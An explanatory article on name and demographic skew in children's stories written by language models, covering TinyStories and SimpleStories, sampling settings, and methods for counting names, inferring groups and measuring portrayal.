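# Name and demographic bias in children's stories written by language models

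## What synthetic children's stories are and what bias in them means

Synthetic children's stories are short stories for young children written by a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. Parents request single stories to read aloud, while researchers request them in bulk, sometimes by the million, and use the resulting synthetic story corpus to train other language models. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) presented the best-known such corpus, also called TinyStories. The model that writes the stories is the generator, and a model that learns from them is a student model.

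Bias in these stories means a systematic skew in their characters and settings. A few names may recur in story after story, girls and boys may have different virtues, and children from one part of the world may always live in a village. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the model makes many of these choices when the person requesting the story was focused on other things.

### How a language model writes a story

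The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A random draw, called sampling, then picks one token according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. A 200-word story takes at least 200 draws.

The outcome of some draws is almost certain. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, gave a small student model of TinyStories the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", and the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to "eat". But grammar and plot rule out very few names after "there was a little girl named", so the outcome depends on the probabilities the model learned in training. This draw also matters more than most, because the name becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the character will normally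 keep it to the end.

Whoever runs the model can make the draws more or less adventurous with a setting called temperature. The model first gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z_i*. The probability of that token at temperature *t*, in the formula that Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) give in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, is

p_i = exp(z_i / t) / Σ_j exp(z_j / t)

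A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. At 0, by convention, the model always takes the likeliest token. Suppose, with invented figures, that only four names are possible at the blank:

| Name | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.8% | 60% | 42.7% |
| B | 14.4% | 25% | 27.6% |
| C | 2.3% | 10% | 17.4% |
| D | 0.6% | 5% | 12.3% |

The order of the names is the same in every column. Temperature raises the odds between any two candidates to the power 1/*t*, which narrows or widens the gap but never reverses it, so the most likely name stays the most likely at any setting. The same setting applies to every other draw in the story, so raising it also makes unsuitable words more likely where only one word makes sense. Peeperkorn and colleagues told Llama 2-Chat, a model from 2023, simply to write a story, at seven temperatures between almost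 0 and 2. Novelty rose only weakly with temperature, and coherence fell.

Many corpus builders also exclude the least likely candidates. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling draws only from the smallest group of most likely candidates whose combined probability exceeds a threshold *p*. With a threshold of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, name D in the table would never appear. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, used those settings for SimpleStories, a successor to TinyStories.

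The probabilities come from training, which has two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The result is a base model, which follows instructions poorly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives an example of one that treats an instruction as a passage to continue. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from instructions paired with good answers, followed by preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without the second model and adjusts the weights directly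 from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports how much data was used to train Olmo 3, an openly documented model. The 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main pre-training. The DPO stage of its chat version used about 260,000 preference pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model.

Preference training matters for names because it compares answers to one request at a time. If a thousand people ask for a story and all get the same well-liked heroine, no single comparison will show the repetition. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which RLHF and DPO left models with a narrower range of outputs than their base models had. The results also depend on whose preferences are used. The overview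 *Large Language Models* (2026) lists an unrepresentative group of labellers and almost entirely English data among the limitations of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

### How TinyStories came about

Language models with around 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely produce more than a few words of coherent English, even after long training. Eldan and Li, both at Microsoft Research, wanted to know whether this was because English requires a large model or because ordinary training text is too broad for a small one. To find out, they needed a corpus that kept grammar, everyday facts and simple reasoning but covered only what a child of three or four knows. Their question did not depend on who the children in the stories were. Models trained on this corpus wrote fluent stories several paragraphs long with fewer than 10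 million parameters, and so did models with a single transformer layer, where a full-size model has dozens.

The generators were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI assistants that had already gone through post-training. Simply requesting stories over and over did not do, since even at a high temperature the output was far too repetitive to train on. So Eldan and Li put the variety into the prompts:

1. They collected about 1,500 basic words, meant to match the vocabulary of a child of three or four, and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives.
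2. For each story a program drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random, and the prompt required the story to combine them.
3. The program also drew a random subset of story features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral, and added those to the prompt.

If the word list split evenly, 500 of each kind, it would allow 125 million different triples before any features came in.

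The sample prompt in the paper specifies a story of three to five paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would probably understand. The story must use the verb "decorate", the noun "thunder" and the adjective "ancient", include dialogue and end badly. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily who lives in an ancient house and loves to decorate her room. She finds a box of shiny decorations in the attic. Thunder frightens her, and she runs to her mother, who hugs her. The roof then falls in on the decorations.

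The story includes all three words, the dialogue and the bad ending. GPT-3.5 added the girl, the name Lily, the mother, the bedroom and the attic, none of which are in the prompt. These additions bring in a good deal of social detail. The child has her own room in a house with an attic, and her mother comforts her while no father appears.

A line of probability makes the gap plain. Write *w* for the random contents of a prompt and *n* for a name. Across the whole corpus,

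P(n) = Σ_w P(w) · P(n | w)

Randomising *w* varies the names only as far as different words lead the generator to different names, and "thunder" and "ancient" are weak hints about what to call a child. Another example in the paper, from a variant of the corpus with instructions attached, has the words "disagree", "network" and "beautiful", and its heroine is also called Lily. A default name is one that a generator picks very often when the prompt does not ask for any, and establishing that Lily is one requires a count of names, not just two examples.

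For each prompt, *Multilingual TinyStories* (Halder and Mukherjee, 2026) randomly draws a character type from a pool of at least 50, a setting from at least 40, an object or problem from at least 50 and a theme from at least 30. A prompt could ask for a curious rabbit, a forest, a lost lantern and a lesson about bravery. Chance therefore decides the setting and partly the hero's sex, since the character pool includes "boy", "girl" and "princess", but the prompt still doesn't specify a name. Finke and colleagues did control names, by instructing the generator to take them from a given list or build them from common words. Their reason was technical. They wanted a small vocabulary, and generators tend to invent names.

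Repetition in these corpora is also less accidental than it looks. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) rebuilt the TinyStories recipe with an open model, then made a second version with the same template but a vocabulary for college-educated adults. Small models learned to write coherently from either version. They did better on corpora with fewer distinct word sequences, and childlike wording mattered little. Developers of tiny models therefore have some reason to accept repetition, up to a point. Finke and colleagues thought TinyStories was far too repetitive, with "once upon a time" in 59% of its stories.

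Researchers still use TinyStories regularly more than three years after its release, mostly for experiments that need little compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on it to study what individual neurons respond to. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) uses it to connect single predictions with nearby passages of training text, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses it to test a method for tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) uses 500,000 of the stories to compare three model designs of equal size. Halder and Mukherjee applied the TinyStories approach to 17 Indian languages, producing a corpus of 132,942 stories. Because this corpus is meant as basic training text for small models in languages that have little of it, the content of its stories is harder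 to dismiss as incidental.

### Three kinds of skew

The most obvious skew is in who appears: which names, how many girls and boys, which ethnic groups, how many animals. Stories can also be skewed in how they portray characters and in their settings. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scheme for classifying portrayal and setting, and applies it to 5,531 bedtime stories from three chat models. Its character attributes describe the protagonist and can be physical (curly blond hair), emotional (sensitive), mental (curious) or moral (generous), with another category for descriptions that don't fit these, such as "a spark within her heart". Its context attributes are the landscape, whether the story is set in a city, town or village, and whether the family is poor, middle-class or wealthy.

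A corpus can have one of these skews without the others. It could have as many girls as boys and still make every girl gentle and every boy bold, or use names from around the world and still put every child in the same kind of suburban house. Fixing one skew, for example by giving the generator a list of names, doesn't guarantee that the others are fixed.

It also matters whom the prompt describes. Rooein and colleagues had models write stories for a parent's son or daughter, who receives the story but need not appear in it. When the parent was a Persian father, GPT-4o titled the daughter's story "The Moon and the Little Star" and the son's "The Brave Little Sparrow". The titles clearly differ in tone, but a count of boys and girls among the characters could miss this difference if the hero is a bird.

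A single story can be misleading evidence of bias. The verb "decorate" in Lily's story was drawn at random, so her love of decorating isn't enough to show a stereotype, though it looks like one. A fair test would check whether girls appear more often across all the stories whose prompt contained "decorate" than in stories about digging or climbing.

### Too many, compared with what

A corpus can have too many Lilys only relative to a reference population. The usual comparison is the representation ratio, a group's share of the corpus divided by its share of the reference population. The same corpus can therefore have different ratios against different reference populations. In another invented case, 8% of the girls in a corpus have a certain name. If 1% of the girls in a country's birth register have that name, the ratio is 8. If 4% of the girls in published picture books have it, the ratio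 against the books is 2.

Each reference measures something different. A birth register shows whether the children in the stories resemble the children who might hear them, but it has to come from the right country. An American register would be little use for stories in Tamil. Published children's books show whether the model departs from what human authors already do. Those books have skews of their own, so a ratio of 1 may mean only that the model has copied them. Human answers to the same prompt come closest to isolating the model's contribution, because people given the same instruction might also use only a few names.

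Portrayal and setting often have no outside reference to compare against. There is no record, for example, of how many real girls are brave. Researchers instead compare one part of a corpus with another, as Rooein and colleagues did with prompts that could differ only in the child's gender or the parent's nationality. This design can show that a model treats daughters and sons differently, but not which treatment is skewed or whether both are.

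A repeated name can be a fault of diversity, of demography, or of both. If a corpus uses only ten names, chosen so that each large group in the population has its fair share, the stories will be monotonous, but no large group is missing. A corpus with five thousand names, all of them English, would not be repetitive, but it would badly misrepresent children in Britain or the United States. A corpus in which a few English names appear in most of the stories has both faults. They need different remedies, because a longer list of names helps with the second only if someone has thought about whose names are on it.

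General measures of variety can miss bias in names and demographics. Halder and Mukherjee judged their corpus diverse after checking it for repeated word sequences and for similarity of meaning between stories. Neither check separately measures the names or the groups they belong to.

### Two routes to harm

Children hear some of these stories. A spokesperson for OpenAI told Good Morning America, a US television programme, that parents co-write bedtime stories with ChatGPT. In *Suck at bedtime stories?* (July 2026), Vivek described StoryKit, an experimental app from Meta that builds a personalised story around a child, toy, setting or lesson the parent chooses. Soon afterwards, in *AI slop stories are spoiling the childhood* (2026), Sarwar complained about personalised AI-written books given to small children as presents. It is unclear how many children such stories reach. *AI and Parenting*,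 a survey by the hospital Lurie Children's, found in April 2026 that 81% of 1,004 American parents had used AI for some parenting task, but bedtime stories are not among the five leading uses it lists. Rooein and colleagues worry that young children are still working out who they are and are more open than adults to what stories imply about people like them. They measured the stories but did not test the effect on listeners.

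Bias can also spread through student models, which learn whatever patterns a corpus contains, wanted or not. Finke and colleagues found that the weights of a small model trained on TinyStories reflected even the stray characters that faulty text encoding had left in the dataset.

TinyStories belongs almost entirely to this second route. Finke and colleagues found graphic violence in it, which makes it unsuitable for young children but matters much less to someone studying a model's neurons. Its prompts consist of random words and plot features, while a parent's request may well mention a daughter, a religion or a country, any of which can change what the generator writes. A skew in one kind of text is therefore only a reason to look for it in the other.

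## How names and demographic groups are counted in a story corpus

To look for a skew in either kind of text, researchers have to list each character's name and perhaps their gender or ethnic group. Programs do most of this work, since a million stories are too many to read by hand. The programs' errors matter most when they affect one group more than another.

### Finding the characters

The simplest method is a pattern search, which looks for a fixed phrase, such as "a girl named" followed by a capitalised word, and records that word. Anyone can repeat the search exactly, and it gives the child's sex along with the name. It suits young children's stories because they introduce their heroes in a few stock ways. But it misses characters introduced differently, as in "Lily loved to paint" or "Tom's friend Ravi came to play". Friends and siblings are often introduced like this, so a pattern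 search counts mostly heroes. If a generator gives heroes common names and their friends unusual ones, the search will overstate how often names repeat.

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained to label the words in a text that name people, places or organisations. It does not need a stock phrase, so it can find Ravi. It is likely to make mistakes with names that are also ordinary words (Rose, Hope, Sunny), with talking animals, and with names that were rare in its training text. The rare names are the most serious problem for a demographic study, because a group will be undercounted if the recogniser misses its names.

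Many recent studies use a language model to extract character names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending four chat models bare requests such as "Write a story", so their corpus is general fiction and not specifically for children. They then had a small GPT model list the first names of all human or human-like characters, leaving out surnames, titles and unnamed roles. Each name had to match the story's text exactly, which let the researchers check for names the model had made up. A rabbit who goes to school probably counts as human-like and a dog who only barks probably doesn't, but two models may apply the term differently.

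Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, tested how often GPT-3.5 makes mistakes when labelling stories. Their corpus has 500,000 stories of up to 100 words, written by five chat models, about Americans at school, at work and with friends, siblings or partners. They labelled 4,600 of the stories by hand and compared these labels with GPT-3.5's to measure its precision, the share of its answers that are right, and its recall, the share of the right answers that it finds.

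| | Precision, names | Recall, names | Precision, gender words | Recall, gender words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as supplied | 97.1% | 97.2% | 92.3% | 80.4% |
| After training on 150 more labelled stories | 98.1% | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

As supplied, the model missed about one in five gender references. It had particular trouble telling singular "they" from plural "they", so it would have undercounted non-binary characters more than others. Average accuracy can hide this kind of error, so a careful study reports recall for each group separately.

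Counting names also requires deciding when two names are the same. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) keep only the first given name, convert it to lower case and strip the accents. These rules merge José and Jose but not Sara and Sarah. They count characters, not mentions, so a Lily named thirty times adds one to the total, and two different Lilys in the same story add two.

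The most common name can depend on whether you count stories or mentions. In Hamilton and Mimno's corpus, Elias appears in 26.5% of stories and Mara in 16.7%, but Mara occurs 5,200 times per million words and Elias 2,428 times. Since the corpus has 12.8 million words, Mara is mentioned roughly twenty times on average in each story that includes the name, and Elias six times.

### From a list of names to a measure of concentration

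A name's share can be a fraction of stories or of named characters. If every story has four named characters and exactly one is named Lily, the name's share is 100% of stories and 25% of named characters. Both figures are easy to understand, but each describes only one name.

Two measures summarise the whole list. Write p_i for the fraction of named characters who have name *i*. Shannon entropy is

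H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and exp(H) is an effective number of names. The Simpson measure starts from Σ p_i², the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name, and its effective number is 1/Σ p_i². If a corpus uses *k* names equally often, both formulas give exactly *k*. They diverge when some names are much more common than others. Suppose three names have shares of 30%, 20% and 10%, and forty more have 1% each:

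| Names | Contribution to H | Contribution to Σ p_i² |
|---|---|---|
| One at 30% | 0.361 | 0.090 |
| One at 20% | 0.322 | 0.040 |
| One at 10% | 0.230 | 0.010 |
| Forty at 1% each | 1.842 | 0.004 |
| Total | 2.755 | 0.144 |

The corpus has 43 different names, but the effective number is exp(2.755), or about 15.7, by entropy and 1/0.144, or about 6.9, by Simpson. The Simpson sum adds the squares of the names' shares, and squaring a small share makes it tiny. The forty rare names therefore account for two-thirds of the entropy but less than 3% of the Simpson sum.

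Replacing the forty rare names with four hundred at 0.1% each raises the entropy figure to 39.5 but the Simpson figure only to 7.1. A child who hears a few of these stories will meet the three common names as often as before, so the Simpson figure is closer to a listener's experience. Entropy is more useful to someone who wants to know how wide a range of names a student model's training data will contain.

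Small samples distort both. The plain Simpson sum includes the chance of picking the same character twice, which is not a real repetition. Mozo Quesada and colleagues remove it by counting pairs. With c_i characters bearing name *i* and *N* characters in all, the probability that two different characters share a name is

Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If the example above came from only 100 characters, this figure would be 0.135 instead of 0.144. In the ordinary output of the 20 models tested, on fiction in four languages that was not specifically for children, the figure averaged 7.3%, as if each model used about fourteen equally common names. Entropy has no equally simple correction. A small sample misses many rare names and tends to make a corpus look less varied than it is, so entropy comparisons should use the same number of characters from each corpus.

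Pooling can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting more variety than either generator produces. If two generators each use ten names equally often and have none in common, each has an effective number of ten, but a corpus drawn half from each has an effective number of twenty.

### Guessing a group from a name

Stories for small children seldom state a character's ethnicity, and a name is often the only clue. The usual method looks the name up in a register of real people and computes

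P(group given name) = people with that name in the group / all people with that name

Inferring a character's gender from their name can work very well. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten chat models for story openings about adults in 106 occupations. They used names rather than pronouns because "he" might refer to a minor character, and a first-person story may contain no "he" or "she". A software package estimated each name's gender, and the researchers dropped names it rated 49% to 51% female. Its estimates were right for 98.77% of 3,000 stories that they labelled by hand. However, their prompt required the full name of a person with a job, which is about the easiest case. The gender of an animal character, such as a mouse called Pip, would be harder to infer.

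Ethnicity is more difficult. Shieh and colleagues could not use the US census, which publishes only surnames, because about 91% of the responses gave characters first names alone. They turned to Florida's voter registration records, in which 27.4 million people had reported their own race. A researcher with such probabilities can assign each name to a group if its probability passes some cut-off. The alternative is fractional counting, which splits each character among the groups in proportion to the probabilities. The estimated share of a group *g* among *n* characters is then

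p(g) = (1/n) Σ P(g given name_i)

and dividing by the group's share of the reference population gives the representation ratio. With 100 characters, three names and invented probabilities, the two methods can disagree:

| Name | Characters | Probability of the group | Fractional count | Count with a 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0.40 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0.70 | 14 | 20 |
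| Total | 100 | | 31 | 20 |

If the group makes up 25% of the reference population, the ratio is 1.24 (over-represented) with fractional counting and 0.80 (under-represented) with the cut-off.

Shieh and colleagues chose fractional counting because a cut-off undercounts groups whose members often share names with the majority. But fractional counting assumes that characters called B divide among the groups as real people called B do, and a generator may well describe all of them as belonging to the majority. The method therefore pulls estimates towards the make-up of the register. Florida's register is 63.87% White, against 59.30% in the 2021 census figures, so a corpus that took its names at random from Florida voters would have a ratio of 1.08 for White characters. This error is modest compared with the median ratios of 1.25 to 1.34 that they found for school and work stories, but it would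 matter in a study with smaller effects.

### Where names mislead

The probability that a person with a given name belongs to a demographic group depends partly on the group's share of the population, so probabilities from a name register apply only to the place it covers. Suppose that in two places, one person in 1,000 within a group has a certain name, compared with one in 10,000 outside it. Where the group is 2% of the population, only 17% of the people with that name belong to it. Where the group is 95%, more than 99% do.

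This produces some strange labels. In Shieh and colleagues' tables, a person named Akira is 61.5% likely to be Black, and one named Pierre 67.9%. Those figures may be fair for Florida, but they would be absurd for characters in a story set in Kyoto or Lyon. The effect on their own study is small, since their prompts specified Americans and only ten of the characters GPT-3.5 wrote had either name. The same lookup would distort the counts far more in a corpus like that of Rooein and colleagues, whose bedtime stories came from prompts naming parents of many nationalities. The gender associated with a name also varies by country. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in the United States.

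Some groups have few distinctive names. Shieh and colleagues found almost no names in their stories with more than a 10% probability of being American Indian or Alaska Native, and they count this as evidence of omission. But a name-based method with a 50% cut-off would find almost no characters from this group, even in a corpus with many of them, if they had names like John and Sarah. The researchers therefore also searched the texts for words such as "Navajo" and "Cherokee".

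Registers can also lack a whole category: Florida's has none for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, and it combines Pacific Islanders with Asians. Shieh and colleagues filled the gap with the countries of origin of people who have Wikipedia biographies, using nationality as a rough substitute for race. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) lists similar weaknesses in its American data. The names come from the 500 most popular for each sex in each decade, and the race labels are statistical associations, not facts about any person.

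A register may have no entry for a name that few parents use, or only a handful of babies on whom to base a probability. Elara, for example, occurs 1,221 times per million words in Hamilton and Mimno's generated stories but 0.0 times, to one decimal place, in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Shieh and colleagues could match 99.98% of their characters, but their texts were about Americans and came from 2023 models. In a newer corpus, Mozo Quesada and colleagues could confirm only 42% to 69% of names in civil registers, depending on the language, when they used a naming method close to how the models name characters unaided.

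Leaving out unmatched names means assuming that they have the same demographic mix as the matched ones. If 30% of characters have no match and a group makes up 20% of the rest, its true share of all characters could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Few studies' findings would hold across a range that wide, so studies should report the proportion of unmatched characters beside every ratio.

Animal characters complicate these counts. A count of names misses a fox who is only ever called "the little fox", although he may be the hero and be called "he" throughout. If a bear is called Benny, an automatic name lookup will assign him an ethnicity that nothing in the story supports. Children's corpora need a separate record of species so that animals can be left out of the ethnicity count but kept in the gender count.

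### Measuring how characters are portrayed

Pronouns can show who a story is about even when it has no names. The crudest method is a majority vote, which labels a story male if more than half of its gendered pronouns are male. This mislabels a story about a girl who spends most of it talking about her brother. Coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same character, avoids this by linking each "he" or "she" to a specific character. Shieh and colleagues had their extracting model collect every word that referred to a given character, then compared those words with fixed lists for male, female and non-binary. They labelled a character "unspecified" if no words matched and "unsure" if words matched more than one list. This method measures how often girls and boys appear and in what roles, such as tutor or struggling pupil, but not whether the story portrays them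 as brave.

To measure themes in stories, many researchers count words from lists that psychologists have compiled for each theme. Two common themes are agency (acting and achieving) and communion (caring and relating to others). In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) applied such lists to about 63,000 short bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son. They divided each count by the length of the text, counted a matching phrase only once and excluded negated words, so that "not brave" did not count as bravery. They then expressed the gap between the daughters' and sons' stories as a log-rate ratio and compared it with human readers' judgements.

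Word lists match words regardless of meaning, so "kind" is counted in both "a kind girl" and "a kind of bird". A more serious problem is that these counts cover every character in the story. A higher rate of agency words in sons' stories means that the language around the hero has shifted, but the words might describe another character, such as a dragon. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore describe their results as shifts in narrative language. Counts are also unreliable for rare themes. Their list of career words matched only 320 times in the whole corpus, and three of the models produced no matches. With so few matches, a handful of stories about a doctor could create or erase a difference.

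A researcher can compare how often every word occurs in the two sets of stories, without choosing themes in advance, and list the words that are more common in one set than the other. This can reveal a stereotype that nobody thought to put in a dictionary. The comparison needs a strict statistical test, because among 5,000 words with no real difference, about 250 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

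Researchers can also train a classifier to guess, from the story alone, whether the prompt mentioned a daughter or a son, and then test it on stories it has not seen. If the two kinds of story are equally common and do not differ, the classifier should be right about half the time. On 1,000 test stories, its accuracy would rarely fall outside 47% to 53% by chance, so a score of 70% would be firm evidence that the model writes differently for daughters and sons.

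A classifier can score well even when the difference between the stories is very small. If the word "princess" occurs only in daughters' stories, that word alone can produce a high score. Researchers have to remove names, pronouns and words like "girl" first, or the classifier will simply use them to identify the child's gender. Even then, a high score doesn't identify the difference or show that it is a stereotype, and a score near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too weak to find a difference. Classifiers work best for flagging possible differences, which word counts or human readers can then explain.

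### Whether a short test could replace all this

Developers have often checked models for bias with a much quicker test, which typically gives the model a fragment or a choice and records one word. Bhetwal and colleagues, for instance, gave small open models a sentence with a blank and asked which of two names fitted better. The models were 2.5 to 22 times as likely to pick the name listed first, an effect larger than any demographic one. The researchers randomised the order to allow for this and describe the task as contrived.

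Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether bias in a short test predicts bias in longer texts. The short test gave a model an occupation followed by "is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The longer texts were bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have that occupation, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male and half with mostly female workforces, and generated at least 30 texts for each occupation and task. They assigned each text the gender of most of its gendered pronouns and dropped texts that had none.

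They scored both kinds of output in three ways. If p_m and p_f are the male and female shares for an occupation, *neutrality* is the average of |p_m − p_f| over all occupations, so that 0 means perfect balance. *Skew* is the average of p_m − p_f, which is positive when men dominate overall. *Stereotype* is the average share that fits the occupation's usual gender minus the share that goes against it. Two invented models, each with one nurse story and one mechanic story repeated many times, show why one score is not enough:

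| Model's habit | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses always female, mechanics always male | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both always female | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Lum and colleagues tested whether the short test ranked models in the same order as the long texts did. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation. For bedtime stories, the correlation was −0.07 on neutrality, 0.57 on skew and 0.36 on stereotype. Across all three tasks and all three scores, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12, and none was significant. Using the short test to choose among the three sizes of Llama 2 would have picked the least biased one for the long texts in three of nine cases, the same rate as guessing. Rewording the prompts for the Llama models did not make the short test a reliable guide to the long texts, and its scores changed more with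 the wording than the long texts' scores did.

This is good reason not to rely on a short test, but it is weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. The study covered nine models, but the probabilities that the short test needs were unavailable for two, so each correlation is based on seven. With seven models, even a correlation of 0.75 would not meet the usual standard of significance. All seven also belong to two older families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. The figure of 0.57 for bedtime stories is consistent with a moderate link on skew.

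Scores on one type of long text were no better at predicting scores on another. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and user profiles, and 0.06 between bedtime stories and language exercises. A developer who wants to know how a model treats girls and boys in bedtime stories therefore has to generate bedtime stories and do the counts on those.

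## Names in TinyStories and SimpleStories

TinyStories is publicly available, but nobody appears to have published a count of first names for the whole corpus. The original paper includes too few stories to substitute for such a count. Eldan and Li give two complete examples from the corpus, both with a heroine named Lily, who has a friend called Timmy in the second. The paper also has a story about Tom and his friend Jane, but the researchers wrote its opening themselves to test student models, so the generator did not choose Tom's name.

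The best published evidence is a count of four-word phrases by Finke and colleagues, who took a random 10% of TinyStories and of their own corpus, SimpleStories, or about 200,000 stories from each. They calculated the percentage of stories that contained each phrase and listed the top twenty for each corpus. The least common phrase on the TinyStories list is in 3.42% of stories, and the least common on the SimpleStories list is in 2.09%. Most phrases missing from a list are therefore no more common than the least common phrase on it.

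| Phrase | TinyStories | SimpleStories |
|---|---|---|
| once upon a time | 59.38% | under 2.09% |
| a little girl named | 16.52% | under 2.09% |
| a little boy named | 5.79% | under 2.09% |
| there was a boy | 3.49% | under 2.09% |
| a girl named mia | under 3.42% | 2.97% |
| a boy named leo | under 3.42% | 2.71% |
| a boy named samuel | under 3.42% | 2.20% |

### Reading the TinyStories figures

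"A little girl named" is about 2.9 times as common as "a little boy named", but this is not the ratio of girls to boys in the corpus. More than three-quarters of the stories contain neither phrase, and some introduce boys in other ways, such as "there was a boy", which is also in the table. If no story contains both boy phrases, together they cover 9.28% of stories, and the ratio falls to 1.8. Including "there was a girl" could add at most 3.42% of stories to the girls' total, which would raise the ratio to 2.1.

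The stock phrases lean towards girls. "She loved to play", "to play with her" and "the little girl was" are all on the TinyStories list, each appearing in about 4% of stories, while their male counterparts are not on the list. But a story can open with a little girl and then mostly follow her brother, so measuring the actual balance would require counting characters.

The list has no names for TinyStories, partly because of the method. "A little girl named Lily" is five words long, and the list only allows phrases of four. "Little girl named lily" would fit, but the researchers dropped any phrase that overlapped a more common one by more than two words, and this one overlaps "a little girl named" by three. The published figures therefore don't show whether most of these little girls were called Lily or had hundreds of different names. SimpleStories tends to leave out "little", so the name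 fits within four words. TinyStories may well have a worse problem with repeated names, though comparing the two lists could easily suggest that only SimpleStories has one.

Finke and colleagues also counted grammatical patterns, and they report 100% for TinyStories for the pattern in "a little girl named Lily.", which is an article, an adjective, a noun, a word like "named", a name and a full stop. This can't be the share of stories that contain the pattern, because the story about thunder that Eldan and Li print introduces "a girl named Lily", with no adjective, and names nobody else. It also conflicts with the 29.9% that Finke and colleagues report for a nearly identical pattern, which adds the verb in front and drops the full stop, as in "was a little boy named Mark". A past-tense verb such as "was" or "met" will come before most introductions of this kind, so a share near 30% is far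 more believable than 100%. Even that share would include introductions of cats and bears as well as children.

A tokeniser's vocabulary offers a rougher way to find out which names are common. A tokeniser is the program that divides text into tokens, and its developers derive its fixed vocabulary from a body of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Common words therefore become single tokens early, and the order in which they do so roughly ranks them by frequency.

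One public vocabulary very likely came from TinyStories or a version of it. "Lily" becomes a single token there before "dog", "girl" or "boy", so the name must have appeared in the source text at least as often as the word "girl". "Tim" becomes a token even earlier, although that entry also covers every "Timmy". Tom, Sue, Max, Sam, Ben, Mia and Lucy follow.

This ranking counts mentions, so it can't be turned into a share of stories or characters. It does make it unlikely that Lily's two appearances in the original paper were a coincidence. It is also a reason to be cautious about the ratio of 2.9 to 1, because the top name is a boy's even though the most common introduction in the corpus is for a little girl.

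### How the SimpleStories prompt handles names

SimpleStories was meant to be a better corpus than TinyStories for studying small models. The project notes list flaws in TinyStories: a small set of formulas, stray characters, duplicate stories, grammatical errors, and bad endings that sometimes became disturbing because the protagonists were children. *Introducing SimpleStories* (Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) adds misspelled words and a vocabulary that was too loose. Neither list includes the repetition of names or the groups those names suggest.

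GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the SimpleStories dataset from prompts that gave it ideas to include rather than words. For each prompt, a program chose one of 63 themes, one of 48 topics, one of 23 styles and one of 26 narrative features, which together allow about 1.8 million combinations. Half the stories also had to use a particular point of grammar, and a third had to be written as if by an imagined author, such as a pedant or a mother. The sample prompt in the paper asks for stories about responsibility that include secret societies, in a lyric style, with inner monologue, from the perspective of someone curious.

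The prompt also includes an instruction to start the story, if possible, with a particular part of speech and letter, such as a noun beginning with "p". The program drew the letters according to their frequency in a reference corpus. Because this changes the first token, every later token is generated from different text. This seems to have made openings more varied, since "once upon a time" is no longer among the twenty most common phrases. But the letter applies only to the story's first word, which will rarely be a name.

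The generator is instructed to build any proper name from common words, as in a place called Silver Lake, and either to leave characters unnamed or to choose their names from a list. Both instructions were meant to keep the vocabulary small, but they are slightly inconsistent, because "Mia" is not a common word in the way "silver" is.

The published prompt has the placeholder "list of names" where the names would go. Finke and colleagues do not report how long the list was, where they found it, or whether they balanced it by sex or origin. They did release the generation code, so an audit of the names would start there. The list is the most important part of the prompt for a study of demographic bias, because it determines which names a model that follows the prompt can use.

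The phrase counts indicate that the generator did not pick names evenly from one fixed list. The published top twenty includes phrases that differ only in their last word, such as "a boy named leo" and "a boy named samuel". Any girl's name that followed "a girl named" in more than 2.09% of stories would therefore appear there, and only Mia does. This makes Mia at least 1.4 times as common in this phrase as any other girl's name, and chance alone would not produce such a gap in samples of this size.

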